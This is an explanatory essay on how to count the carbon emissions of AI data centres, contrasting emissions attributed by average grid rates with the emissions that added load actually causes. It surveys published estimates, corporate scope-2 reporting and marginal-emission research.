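# Total and added emissions: which counterfactual the environmental case against AI needs

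## What is the difference between the emissions attributed to AI and the emissions it adds?

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computers that use electricity, and much of the world's electricity comes from power stations that release carbon dioxide (CO2) by burning coal, gas or oil. Two quantities describe the effect of AI's electricity use on the climate. *Attributed emissions* are the share of existing emissions that an accounting rule assigns to AI as one of many electricity users. *Added emissions* are total emissions with AI minus total emissions without it. The two figures can differ widely for the same data center in the same hour, and either can be larger.

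### Watts, data centres and the grid

A watt measures how fast a device uses energy, and a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. Figures for power grids use larger units. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws 1 GW continuously uses 1,000 MWh every hour.

AI systems run mainly in data centres, buildings that house servers (computers that process and store data) and their supporting equipment. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre. Cooling uses from about 7% at efficient large sites to over 30% at less efficient company-run ones. According to the IEA, a traditional data centre draws between 10 and 25 MW, while a large AI centre can exceed 100 MW, which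 over a year is as much electricity as 100,000 households use. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects about 950 TWh for 2030. The 2025 total covers all computing in data centres, not only AI.

Some data centres burn fuel on site, for instance in backup generators, but *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) traces most of their emissions to the electricity they use. The climate effect of a data centre therefore depends mostly on emissions from power plants elsewhere.

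Total generation and total load must match almost instantaneously. William Hogan, an energy-policy scholar at Harvard, lists this physical constraint among the basic facts of power systems in *Scope 2* (2025). So when a data centre starts up its servers, some plant has to raise its output within moments, and a system operator coordinates which plant does so.

Grid operators choose which plants to run mainly by running cost. Once a wind farm or solar park exists, another megawatt-hour from it costs very little, whereas a gas plant has to burn more fuel for each one. Using the cheapest plants first keeps down the total cost of meeting demand. According to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *Electric generator dispatch depends on system demand* (2012), nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar plants have the lowest running costs, coal and gas plants come next, and the most expensive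 units run only when demand peaks. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, likewise uses its least expensive resources first and keeps small, fast-starting units for the peaks. Congested transmission lines or slow start-up times can make operators depart from this order, and they sometimes tell wind farms to produce less than they could, which is called curtailment.

The plants that grid operators call on first are often already at full output, so the extra power for a new load comes from whichever plant still has spare capacity, not a little from every plant on the grid. This is why attributed and added emissions differ.

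### Sharing out a total, or comparing two worlds

Electricity carries no label of origin. Power in a meshed network flows along every parallel path at once, and Hogan argues that nobody can meaningfully connect one generator with one user. A company that wants to state "its" emissions needs a rule for dividing up the total. *Attributional accounting* applies such a rule, and the simplest one divides emissions in proportion to electricity use:

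attributed emissions = own electricity use × (total emissions ÷ total electricity use)

The fraction in brackets is the grid's *average emission rate*, in tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) puts world emissions for 2024 at roughly 13.8 billion tonnes from nearly 30,000 TWh, or about 0.46 to 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour. According to the same paper, this average does not capture how emissions change when someone adds load.

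*Consequential accounting* estimates that change:

added emissions = total emissions with the load − total emissions without it

The *marginal emission rate* is the added emissions divided by the extra megawatt-hours. Once a load is running, nobody can observe the world without it, so the accountant has to describe that world in a *baseline*. A different baseline can give a different figure for added emissions.

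Matthew Brander, a carbon-accounting scholar at the University of Edinburgh, shows how attributional and consequential accounting can give opposite results. In *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* (2021), he describes Scottish whisky distillers who reduced the emissions in their own accounts by burning leftover grain in place of fossil fuel. But livestock farmers had been feeding that grain to their animals, and they now bought more soy, whose cultivation drives deforestation abroad. An attributional account of the distillery leaves out the soy, while a consequential account has to include it because the distillers' decision led to the extra demand. When a reader suggested that the grain might otherwise have rotted and given off methane, Brander agreed that burning it would then avoid those emissions, so the consequential result depends on what would have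 happened to the grain if it had not been burned.

### A worked example

Suppose a grid serves a steady demand of 10 GW. Zero-carbon plants supply 4 GW and are already at full output. Gas plants supply the other 6 GW and emit 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. In one hour the gas plants generate 6,000 MWh and emit 2,400 tonnes. The whole grid supplies 10,000 MWh in that hour, so its average emission rate is 0.24 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

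Now a data centre connects and draws 1 GW. Only the gas plants have spare capacity, so their output rises from 6 GW to 7 GW, and the grid's emissions rise by 400 tonnes an hour to 2,800. Those 400 tonnes are the data centre's added emissions. Its attributed emissions are calculated from the grid's average, which is 2,800 tonnes ÷ 11,000 MWh, or about 0.255 tonnes per MWh. The data centre uses 1,000 MWh each hour, so about 255 tonnes are attributed to it.

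The missing 145 tonnes are still emitted, but they are now attributed to the homes and factories that were already there. Those users consume exactly what they did the day before, yet their combined attributed emissions rise from 2,400 to about 2,545 tonnes because the average rate that everyone shares has gone up.

Suppose a different grid also has 10 GW of demand during a windy hour. Zero-carbon plants supply 8 GW, and the operator keeps 2 GW of gas running for reliability. The operator is also curtailing 1 GW of wind power because there is no demand for it. The grid emits 800 tonnes an hour. When the data centre connects, the operator supplies it with the curtailed wind power and leaves gas output unchanged. Emissions stay at 800 tonnes, so the data centre adds nothing. The accounting rule still assigns it an eleventh of the total, about 73 tonnes, and the combined emissions assigned to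 all other users fall by the same amount.

| Tonnes of CO2 per hour | Gas meets the new load | Spare wind meets the new load |
|---|---|---|
| Grid emissions before | 2,400 | 800 |
| Grid emissions after | 2,800 | 800 |
| Added by the data centre | 400 | 0 |
| Attributed to the data centre | 255 | 73 |
| Change in existing users' accounts | +145 | −73 |

The general rule is short. Write *a* for the average emission rate before the data centre connects and *m* for the marginal rate at which the grid meets its demand. If *m* stays constant over the whole of the new load, then

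added − attributed = new load × (existing load ÷ total load) × (*m* − *a*)

With the gas figures this is 1,000 × (10 ÷ 11) × (0.4 − 0.24), or 145 tonnes. An attributed figure therefore understates the emissions a new load adds where the marginal plants are dirtier than the average, and overstates them where they are cleaner. The understatement can be large on a grid with low average emissions. *Average vs. Marginal Emissions*, a page by WattTime, which promotes marginal rates, quotes guidance for cryptocurrency miners on this case. A miner who sets up on a grid rich in hydropower can report low attributed emissions even if the new load makes a fossil-fuelled plant start up.

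### What each figure can and cannot do

A company that tries to reduce only its attributed emissions can increase total emissions. In *ElectricityEmissions.jl* (2024), Gorka, Rhodes and Roald tested this on a model grid with 158 generators, a year of hourly data and four data centres of 250 MW each. They let the data centres shift work between sites and hours of the day to where and when the average emission rate was lowest. The data centres' attributed emissions fell by 3.7%, but total emissions on the grid rose by 0.33%, about 52,000 tonnes over the year, and the emissions attributed to all other users rose by 1.3%. When the data centres followed the lowest marginal rate instead, total emissions fell by 1%. The marginal plants in this model are much dirtier than the average, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a real grid, but the same mechanism exists there. On 10 June 2021, California's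 average rate was lowest in the late afternoon, but the grid was discarding renewable power earlier in the day. A user who waited for the lowest average rate would probably have caused more of that power to be wasted.

Marginal rates also have a failing: applying them to every user does not give the true total. *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment* (Brander, Burrit and Christ, 2019) describes a market in which four suppliers step in one after another to meet a demand of 45 units. The last supplier emits 10 kilograms per unit, and the earlier ones emit less. Applying the last supplier's rate to all 45 units gives 450 kilograms, but the suppliers together emit only 315. The gap was wider on the model grid that Gorka and colleagues used, where applying the marginal rate to every user gave 33.0 million tonnes, though the grid emitted 15.8 million. Emissions attributed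 at the average rate always sum to the true total, which is necessary for splitting a carbon budget among companies or checking whether all their targets together are enough.

There is some dispute over which of the two quantities is more objective. Hogan calls the matching of users to power plants a fiction but considers marginal emissions well defined, because operators can calculate how the plants they are running would respond to a small change in load. Brander describes an attributional result as physically measurable and a consequential one as an estimate that no instrument could check. They are talking about different steps of the calculation. Instruments can measure a grid's total emissions, but dividing that total among users requires a convention. Calculating the emissions a data centre adds requires no such convention, but it involves comparing emissions with and without the data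 centre, and one of those two figures always comes from a model.

In *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting* (2025) ("allocational" is his word for attributional), Michael Gillenwater, who co-founded the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, uses average rates to divide responsibility for emissions and marginal rates to estimate the effects of a decision. He warns against combining the two in one metric, since an attributional account compares this year with an earlier year and a consequential one compares it with what this year would have been had the decision been different. Brander gives the example of British government guidance that once let companies enter recycled waste as a negative number in their accounts because recycling avoids landfill emissions. The resulting totals did not add up to national emissions or show what any decision had changed.

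Most published figures for AI are attributional. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) observes that academic studies mostly use the average rate because it is the easiest to obtain, and that marginal rates which allow for new power plants tell "a different story". *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) applies annual average rates to the largest American sites. It says that anyone deciding when or where to run a new data centre needs consequential methods, but leaves that analysis to future research. Attributional figures are sound as shares, but they mislead readers who take them for the amount by which emissions would fall if AI were gone.

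### One more prompt, one more data centre, the whole industry

"Without AI" is itself ambiguous, and so is "marginal". People use the word for changes that differ in size by many orders of magnitude.

One more prompt changes electricity demand only slightly and for a moment. The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. Video generation and long autonomous tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request, but even one such request is too small to notice on the scale of a grid.

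A new data centre may draw 100 MW or more for many years. At first, existing power plants run harder to supply it, and those plants form the *operating margin*. A lasting increase in demand also affects which plants companies build, delay or close, which is called the *build margin*. The GHG Protocol sets standards that companies use to report their emissions. Its consultation paper, *Consequential Electricity-Sector Emissions Impacts*, says operating-margin emission rates are best suited to small, temporary changes and suggests build-margin rates for large, permanent ones.

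The AI industry as a whole draws tens of gigawatts across many countries, so no single plant or type of plant is the marginal one. For changes on the scale of an entire technology, Brander and colleagues suggest describing two complete scenarios and comparing their total emissions.

A marginal emission rate measures how steeply emissions rise at the present level of demand. That slope changes as plants fill up, so a rate that is right for a small change in demand can be badly wrong for a large one. Suppose the gas plants in the earlier example had only 2 GW to spare, and oil-fired plants emitting 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour met any demand beyond that. The first gigawatt of data centres would add 400 tonnes an hour. Three gigawatts would add 800 tonnes from gas and 700 from oil, or 1,500 tonnes an hour, where the original rate would have predicted 1,200. Simulations by Gorka and colleagues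 show the same effect at a modest scale. Data centres that shifted their work according to marginal rates were expected to cut the emissions assigned to them by 4.2%, but cut them by only 0.9% because the shifting changed which plants were at the margin.

When changes are large, the emissions that each would add alone also may not sum to what they add together. Suppose two data centres of 1 GW each want to connect to the windy grid, which had 1 GW of wind to spare. Either alone would add no emissions, but together they would use up the spare wind and need another gigawatt of gas, which adds 400 tonnes an hour. Each owner can correctly say that their site would add nothing if the other were not built, and a critic would still be right that the pair adds 400 tonnes an hour. Similarly, the AI industry can add a lot of emissions even if a single prompt or site adds little.

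An environmental objection to AI could rest on several of these quantities. Some critics may mean that AI companies should answer for a fair share of the emissions from the grids they use, whatever those grids would have emitted anyway. Others may mean that AI has made emissions higher than they would have been. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* draws a similar distinction between accountability, which a rule can assign to one party, and blame, which follows causes and can fall on many people at once. Its example is a window that breaks when ten people throw rocks at it together. A defender of AI who replies that a given data centre runs on spare wind power has answered an objection about added emissions, but only for that site. The reply may not answer a critic who was talking about shares, or about the industry as a whole. Anyone judging the objection therefore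 first needs to establish which of these quantities it is about.

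## How large are the emissions attributed to AI, and how are they counted?

Recent studies attribute about 170 to 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year to the world's data centres, a little over 1% of emissions from electricity generation. AI's share is much less certain. Estimates for 2024 and 2025 range from about 20 million to 80 million tonnes, mainly because the big operators don't publish how much of their electricity goes to AI. These totals are calculated by multiplying estimated electricity use by an average emission rate, so an error in either causes a proportional error in the result.

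### A count of 403 American sites

Gianluca Guidi and colleagues counted emissions from only the largest American sites, the "hyperscale" data centres that cloud companies run or rent, for *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. The team started with 675 sites from a commercial directory and kept the 403 whose floor area they could confirm, partly from satellite images. They had power capacity figures for all but six of these and estimated the rest with a statistical model.

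A site's capacity is the most power its electrical equipment can deliver. Average draw is lower, so Guidi and colleagues estimated electricity use by multiplying capacity by the hours in a year and by a load factor. The 403 sites have an average capacity of 39.9 MW, or about 16 GW in total. They would use 141 TWh a year at full power, and they use about 82 TWh at the central load factor of 0.58. The true load factor isn't public, so the team also tried values from 0.48 to 0.70, which gave 68 to 99 TWh for the year from May 2024 to April 2025.

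To decide which power plants to count, the team assigned each data centre to its balancing authority, the body that keeps electricity supply equal to demand in a region. The team then divided the site's electricity use among the region's plants in proportion to their annual output, so a plant that generates 10% of the region's electricity is counted as supplying 10% of the data centre's. This gave 37 to 54 million tonnes of CO2, with 45 million in the central case. The data centres' electricity averaged 0.545 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.370 for the whole country, and the team concluded that hyperscale sites cluster in regions with unusually dirty electricity.

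That conclusion is doubtful, because the rate is too high for the fuel mix reported in the same paper. Coal supplies 15.2% of the electricity attributed to the sites and gas 38.2%, and nearly all the rest is nuclear or renewable. Coal plants emit roughly 1 tonne per megawatt-hour and gas plants roughly 0.4, so this mix should emit about 0.3. Guidi and colleagues probably left out nuclear, wind and solar output when they calculated the rate for the PJM region. Their methods section calls it a "combustion" rate, and dividing PJM's emissions by the output of its fuel-burning plants alone gives almost exactly the 0.535 they report. If they did this everywhere, the central total should be nearer 25 million tonnes than 45 million, and the sites' electricity is no dirtier than the national average.

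In *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025), Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, had already questioned a nearly identical rate in an earlier preprint by the same team. De Vries-Gao found it unexpected that the rate rose while grids were getting cleaner, and noted that the preprint gave no reason. The environmental reports of Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Tesla imply grid averages of only 0.32 to 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

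The electricity estimate looks sounder. IEA figures imply that all American hyperscale sites used roughly 120 TWh in 2024. A sample that leaves out 272 of the 675 known sites could plausibly account for 68 to 99 TWh of that.

### The world total

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA. Their use was about 1.6% of the world's electricity. For 2024, the IEA put the emissions from generating their electricity at about 182 million tonnes.

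Greenpeace commissioned a second global estimate from the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute. In *The Regional Climate Divide of Data Centers*, Gröger and Behrens (2026) attribute at least 170 million tonnes to data centres in 2025. Their figure, like several below, is in CO2 equivalent, which also counts other greenhouse gases. They scaled the electricity use of about 6,700 data centres in a commercial database to match the IEA's 485 TWh, then applied the average emission rate of each regional grid, disregarding companies' contracts for clean power.

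Because of the scaling, their work isn't an independent check on the IEA's electricity figure, but it does provide a breakdown by region. The United States accounts for 247 TWh, just over half, and Europe for 86 TWh. Emissions, including those from cooling and other overheads, average 0.26 tonnes per megawatt-hour delivered to the computers in Europe, 0.41 in the United States, 0.70 in China and 0.90 in India.

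Gröger and Behrens say "at least" because commercial databases miss many corporate, military and government sites. For Germany, their method yields 11 TWh, while the economics ministry's figure is 22 TWh. An earlier Öko-Institut study, which started from aggregate figures instead of individual sites, estimated 651 TWh worldwide for 2025. At the same average emission rate, that would mean emissions of about 230 million tonnes. Gröger and Behrens are wrong that 485 TWh is about 4% of world electricity.

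### How much of it is AI?

Data centres also stream video, store files and run websites and company software. Estimates of AI's share vary widely, according to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), partly because data are lacking on the energy each kind of work uses. De Vries-Gao reviewed the disclosures of eleven large buyers of AI hardware and found that none reported electricity or emissions for AI separately. Two, ByteDance and CoreWeave, published no environmental report.

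One way to avoid this problem is to count the hardware. De Vries-Gao started from an estimate based on how many AI chips the supply chain can make. In that estimate, AI systems drew 9.4 GW at the end of 2024 and could draw 23 GW by the end of 2025. Over a full year, those loads would use 82 and 201 TWh. He multiplied these totals by the IEA's average emissions for data centres, 0.396 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and got 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of emissions for 2025.

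This range comes from two assumptions about AI's power demand, not from a margin of error in the usual sense. The lower end is calculated as if demand stayed at its 2024 level all year, and the upper end as if all the hardware expected by December was already running in January. If the power estimates are right, the true figure lies somewhere between. At the upper end, AI would use about 40% of all data-centre electricity in 2025, whereas the IEA put its share at 15% in 2024.

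The other way is to identify the data centres that run AI. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, assembled public records on 9,946 data centres and found direct evidence of AI hardware or purpose-built AI facilities at 181. They trained a model to recognise features these sites share, such as liquid cooling and high power per rack, and used it to pick out likely AI sites among the rest. Confirmed sites count in full. Borderline sites get a weight between 0 and 1, based on how often they still qualified when the team repeated the classification 5,000 times with random disturbances. A weight of 0.6 does not mean that AI uses 60% of a site's electricity.

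For 2024 this gives 57.2 TWh and 20.4 million tonnes of CO2, 70% of it in the United States. The range of 19.3 to 21.0 million tonnes greatly understates the overall uncertainty, because it reflects uncertainty about how much power the sites draw but not about which sites belong on the list or how much CO2 each grid emits. The total includes non-AI work at mixed sites that qualify, and it can miss AI running in ordinary data centres.

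Even so, 57 TWh is close to the 62 TWh that the IEA's 15% share implies for the same year. The IEA reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. If electricity use at the sites on Xie and colleagues' list grew at that pace and their average emission rate held steady, the sites used about 86 TWh in 2025 and accounted for about 31 million tonnes of emissions, just under the bottom of de Vries-Gao's range. Those totals would be about 18% of data-centre electricity and 0.2% of the world's emissions from power generation.

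| Estimate | What it covers | Electricity (TWh) | Average rate (tonnes per MWh) | Attributed emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidi and colleagues | 403 large US sites, 2024–25 | 68–99 | 0.545 (probably too high) | 37–54 |
| Gröger and Behrens | All data centres, 2025 | 485 | 0.35 | at least 170 |
| de Vries-Gao | AI hardware, 2025 | 82–201 | 0.396 | 32.6–79.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | AI-oriented sites, 2024 | 57 | 0.36 | 20.4 |

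All four cover only the running of data centres. Making the chips and constructing the buildings causes further emissions, which companies report under another heading.

### Two figures for the same electricity

Companies that follow the GHG Protocol sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers fuel they burn themselves, scope 2 covers the electricity they buy, and scope 3 covers the rest of their supply chain, including new buildings and equipment. Companies can calculate scope 2 emissions with two methods, which can give very different results.

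The *location-based method* uses the average emission rate of the grid where a company consumes electricity. The *market-based method* uses the rate of the electricity the company has bought by contract or certificate. Suppose a company uses 100 MWh on a grid that averages 0.4 tonnes per MWh, and holds certificates for 80 MWh from a wind farm. Its emissions are 40 tonnes by the location-based method and 8 tonnes by the market-based method, which applies the grid's rate only to the 20 MWh without a certificate. Strictly, the rate for those 20 MWh should be higher, because it should exclude clean power that other buyers have already claimed. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Alphabet, Google's parent company, notes that comprehensive rates of this kind exist only for Europe, so elsewhere two customers may count the same clean electricity.

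Alphabet's scope 2 emissions for 2025 were 15.15 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.82 million by the market-based method. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Amazon gives a market-based figure of 3.74 million tonnes in the main schedule and a location-based figure of 21.82 million in a footnote. For both companies, the location-based figure is more than five times the market-based one.

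The gap between location-based and market-based emissions depends on where a company can buy clean power. Alphabet's location-based figure is about fifteen times its market-based figure in North America, but only about 1.2 times in Asia and the Pacific (2.25 million tonnes against 1.88 million). That region accounts for 15% of the company's location-based emissions and two-thirds of its market-based emissions. Alphabet still reports that 100% of its electricity came from renewable sources, because it calculates that percentage globally over a full year.

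The two methods can give opposite directions of change. Google's reported scope 2 emissions fell by 3% in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"* reports that the company's electricity consumption grew by 37%. Its location-based emissions rose by 34%, from the 11.28 million tonnes that de Vries-Gao lists for 2024 to 15.15 million. Both of Amazon's figures rose in 2025, the location-based one by 23% and the much smaller market-based one by 34%.

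In Computer Weekly, the Kairos Fellowship, an advocacy group, accused Google of using market-based figures "to obscure real emissions". A reader who sees only the market-based figure will underestimate how much power Google draws from fossil-fuelled grids. But both methods are attributional and differ only in how they share out emissions, so the location-based figure isn't the "real" one either. Whether the contracts behind a market-based figure lower total emissions depends on what sellers of clean power would have done without them.

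### Amazon's total and Amazon's rate

Amazon reports a footprint of 80.85 million tonnes for 2025, up 16% from 69.55 million in 2024. Headlines about AI often use this number, but it also covers delivery vans, packaging and everything else the company does. Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge* points out that Amazon publishes no separate figure for its cloud business. AI affects the total through data-centre construction as well as electricity. Purchased electricity makes up 5% of the footprint when counted by the market-based method. Counting it by the location-based method instead would raise the footprint to about 99 million tonnes and electricity's share to 22%.

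Emissions per dollar of revenue rose by only 3.5%, from 109.0 to 112.8 grams. The rest of the 16% increase came from revenue growth, which the same figures imply was about 12%. Dividing by revenue removes the effect of a company's size, which can be useful or misleading depending on the purpose.

In November 2026 Amazon announced a new target to cut emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute, which assesses corporate climate pledges, objected that the target requires no reduction in absolute emissions. *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (Clancy, 2026) also quotes his view that the target continues a pattern of weak pledges and lobbying for looser accounting rules. Chris Roe, Amazon's director of worldwide carbon, defended the measure as a signal of how far the electricity itself is decarbonising. He said that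 Amazon had derived the target from the IEA's net-zero roadmap for the power sector and would keep publishing its absolute emissions.

Day is right about the arithmetic. If the rate falls by 65%, total emissions from electricity still rise if Amazon's 2030 consumption exceeds about 2.9 times the 2019 level. Outsiders can't yet tell how likely that is, because Amazon has disclosed neither the 2019 rate nor its electricity consumption. Roe's point also holds, because a total depends on both how clean the supply is and how much the business grows. But a company can also lower its rate by expanding where electricity is cleaner. Suppose it uses 10 TWh at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, then opens sites that use another 10 TWh at 0.1. Its average rate falls from 0.4 to 0.25, while its total rises from 4 to 5 million tonnes.

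### Subtracting AI's total from the world's

None of these attributed totals measures how much lower emissions would be without AI, and AI can still add emissions while its attributed total falls. Xie and colleagues project that AI sites in Oregon will nearly double their electricity use by 2030 while their attributed emissions halve, because the state's grid is getting cleaner. Oregon's emissions might fall further without those sites.

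By the same team's figures, AI-oriented sites in the United States used 38 TWh of electricity in 2024, and the attributed emissions were 14.2 million tonnes. The emissions they added depend on which source supplied the extra electricity. If a single source had supplied all of it, gas plants at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour would have added about 15 million tonnes, coal plants about 38 million, and wind power that would otherwise have gone to waste none. The real response was presumably a mixture, but the attributed total would look much the same in every case. Narrowing the range requires evidence about which power plants raise their output when a data centre draws more power.

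## Which power plants respond when a data centre draws more power?

In the United States, mostly gas and coal plants respond when demand rises, because in most hours they are the ones with spare capacity. Which of them respond depends on the hour, fuel prices and where the data centre connects to the grid. Estimates of the marginal emission rate, the CO2 emitted per extra megawatt-hour, range from about 0.1 tonnes where hydropower is plentiful to above 0.7 where coal plants respond. Nobody can check these estimates by direct measurement, and the organisations that supply emissions data disagree about how much that matters.

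### How the grid finds the extra power

Operators of American power markets recalculate how much each plant should produce every 5 to 15 minutes. Gorka and colleagues describe this as finding the cheapest set of plant outputs that meets demand everywhere without overloading a transmission line or pushing a plant past its limits. When a data centre draws more power, the next calculation gives a slightly different set of outputs. The plants whose output changes are the operating margin at that moment.

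The operating margin changes over the day. At noon in spring it may be solar parks with spare output, and by evening gas plants. Operators rank plants by cost, not emissions, so the plant that responds can be dirtier or cleaner than those already running.

Transmission limits also affect which plants respond. Suppose three identical lines connect three towns in a triangle. The first town has a cheap hydropower plant, the second a coal plant and the third a data centre. Two-thirds of the power that either plant sends to the data centre flows along the direct line, and one-third goes through the other town. If the line from the hydro plant to the data centre is full and the data centre needs one more megawatt, raising the output of either plant alone would overload that line, because it also carries a third of the coal plant's power. The operator has to raise the coal plant's output by 2 MW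 and lower the hydro plant's by 1 MW. If the coal plant emits 1 tonne per megawatt-hour, the data centre's extra megawatt-hour adds 2 tonnes, twice the coal plant's own rate.

Total emissions can also fall when the data centre draws more power. If the first town has a cheap coal plant and the second has a more expensive gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the same adjustment adds 0.8 tonnes from gas and removes 1 tonne from coal. Because of effects like these, researchers calculate *locational marginal emissions*, a separate marginal rate for each connection point (or "node") on the grid.

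### Three ways to estimate the response

An analyst with a model of the operator's optimisation can calculate how each plant's output would change if demand at one node rose by a tiny amount. They then multiply each change by the plant's emission rate and add up the results to get the marginal rate at that node. This method accounts for congestion and for several plants responding at once. It assumes that the model has the right costs and line limits, that operators follow its solution, and that the change in demand is small. The results can fluctuate sharply. Gorka and colleagues plotted PJM's data for Chicago on 13 August 2023, and the five-minute marginal rates swing far more than the hourly average rate.

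Statistical regression needs no model of the grid. Holland, Kotchen and colleagues (2022), in *Why marginal CO2 emissions are not decreasing for US electricity*, used hourly emissions from monitors on most American fossil-fuel plants, together with hourly demand in each of the three large grids that cover the country. For each grid and year they fitted

emissions in an hour = β × demand in that hour + a constant for that month and time of day + error

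The coefficient β is the marginal rate. In effect, the regression compares 5 p.m. on a July day when demand was unusually high with 5 p.m. on other days that same month. It captures imports, outages and congestion without modelling them. But it assumes that nothing else that affects emissions changes with those swings in demand. It also assumes that the plants that respond to the swings, which come largely from the weather, would serve a new data centre. That is doubtful, because a data centre draws nearly the same power all month, and the constants in the equation absorb such steady demand.

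The third method is to identify which fuel is on the margin. Operators know which plants set the market price in each interval, and an analyst can assume that those plants would supply the next megawatt-hour. ISO New England, which runs that region's grid, publishes two versions of its marginal emission rates for 2024, one weighting price-setting plants by time and the other by the demand they serve. The method is simple, but it can mislead when the price-setting plant is a battery or a dam, because its extra output now has to be made up later.

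### A year on the western grid

*Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Cote and Sun, 2025) applies the first method to the western United States grid. Its model has 1,493 nodes and 1,919 lines. In it, coal plants emit 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour and gas plants emit 0.45. Cote and Sun solved the model for every hour of a year. Where several solutions were equally cheap, they chose the one with the lowest emissions. A gift from Meta, which owns large data centres, paid for part of the work.

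The marginal rate followed three regional patterns. In the Pacific Northwest and Montana, where hydropower and wind often respond, it averaged about 0.09 tonnes per megawatt-hour and was stable. In Idaho, Wyoming, Colorado and Utah it averaged about 0.71, because coal plants often respond there. Idaho's summer average was higher than a coal plant's own rate, as in the triangle example. Across California and the Southwest the rate varied with sunshine. The demand-weighted marginal rate for the whole grid was 0.672, more than three times the average emission rate of 0.202. Zero-carbon plants generated about three-quarters of the electricity in the model, but outside the Northwest they seldom had spare output.

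This implies that a data centre adds the least emissions in the Northwest. To test the value of timing, Cote and Sun placed data centres in eight western cities and let them move up to 20% of their load between sites and hours of the same day. Seattle took on extra work at all hours, while the other sites moved work towards late night and early morning. They moved little of it to midday, even though solar power lowers the marginal emissions rate across much of the region then. Full transmission lines kept the surplus solar power from reaching most of the cities, and only Sacramento's marginal rate clearly dipped at midday. A data centre in Los Angeles that followed a regional signal could easily pick the wrong hours.

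The data centres did worse when they moved work to wherever power was cheapest. Total emissions rose because work shifted from Los Angeles and Reno to Salt Lake City and Denver, where cheap coal plants supplied the extra power.

Marginal rates predicted the effects of these changes fairly well. When Cote and Sun reran their model with data centres of 100 or 200 MW each, emissions fell by 86% to 92% of the predicted amount. They also added a constant 200 MW load at 1,000 randomly chosen combinations of node and hour, and total emissions rose by 114% of the predicted amount. Gorka and colleagues had found a much larger shortfall on their smaller model grid. Cote and Sun attribute the difference to size, because a large grid can absorb a data centre without much change in which plants respond. Since the predictions and the results come from the same model, the test shows that the rates hold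 for a 200 MW change within the model, but not how closely the model resembles the West.

The resemblance is open to doubt. The capacity and output that Cote and Sun report imply that hydro plants in the model ran at 81% of capacity and gas plants at only 5.5%. Real dams depend on river flow and typically produce about half that much. This helps explain why the model's average emission rate is so low compared with Holland and colleagues' figure for the West in 2019, which is equivalent to 0.33 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The model also treats every hour separately, so a dam that releases more water at 6 p.m. has no less at 9 p.m. On the real grid, a gas plant may have to make up the difference later, unless the dam was spilling water anyway. The Northwest's rate of 0.09 is therefore probably too low, and the ranking of the regions is more trustworthy than the rates.

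### Average and marginal rates often disagree

Many regions besides the West have very different average and marginal rates. *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals* (Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues, 2024) compared the two rates hour by hour for 65 regions around the world in 2022. In 36 of them the rates were negatively correlated over the day, so hours with a low average rate tended to have a high marginal one. Only one region had a strong positive correlation.

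The team then scheduled one-hour computing jobs that could wait up to a day. Choosing hours by the average rate cut emissions by 18% when measured by that rate, and choosing them by the marginal rate cut emissions by 11% when measured by the marginal rate. Each schedule increased emissions when measured by the other rate.

The location with lower emissions can also depend on whether one compares average or marginal rates. California's average rate is five times that of Ontario, where nuclear and hydro plants supply most of the power. But those plants have little to spare, so gas may supply an additional load, whereas California sometimes has wind and solar power going to waste. The marginal rate can therefore be lower in California, at least until the new load uses up the surplus.

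The count of 36 should be treated with caution. The average rates came from Electricity Maps and the marginal rates from another data supplier, WattTime, so part of the disagreement may come from their methods. A negative correlation also matters little where one rate hardly moves, as with Arizona's marginal rate on the day the team plotted. A later paper, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025), compares two days a week apart in January 2023 and finds that the average rate followed a similar pattern on both, while the marginal rate varied significantly. Two days are weak evidence, but operators can't plan around the marginal rate if its pattern doesn't repeat.

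Average and marginal rates can also diverge over time. Between 2010 and 2019 the average emission rate of American electricity fell by 28%, but Holland and colleagues found that the marginal rate rose by 7%. By 2019 the marginal rate was 0.59 tonnes per megawatt-hour and the average was 0.39. The main cause was a change in how companies used their coal plants, which had run steadily while gas plants followed demand. Cheap gas then let gas plants run steadily, so coal plants had to follow demand more often. In the West, an extra kilowatt-hour of demand drew 0.11 kilowatt-hours from coal plants in 2010 and 0.22 ten years later. Coal plants also burn fuel less efficiently when they run below capacity, which raised the marginal rate a little more.

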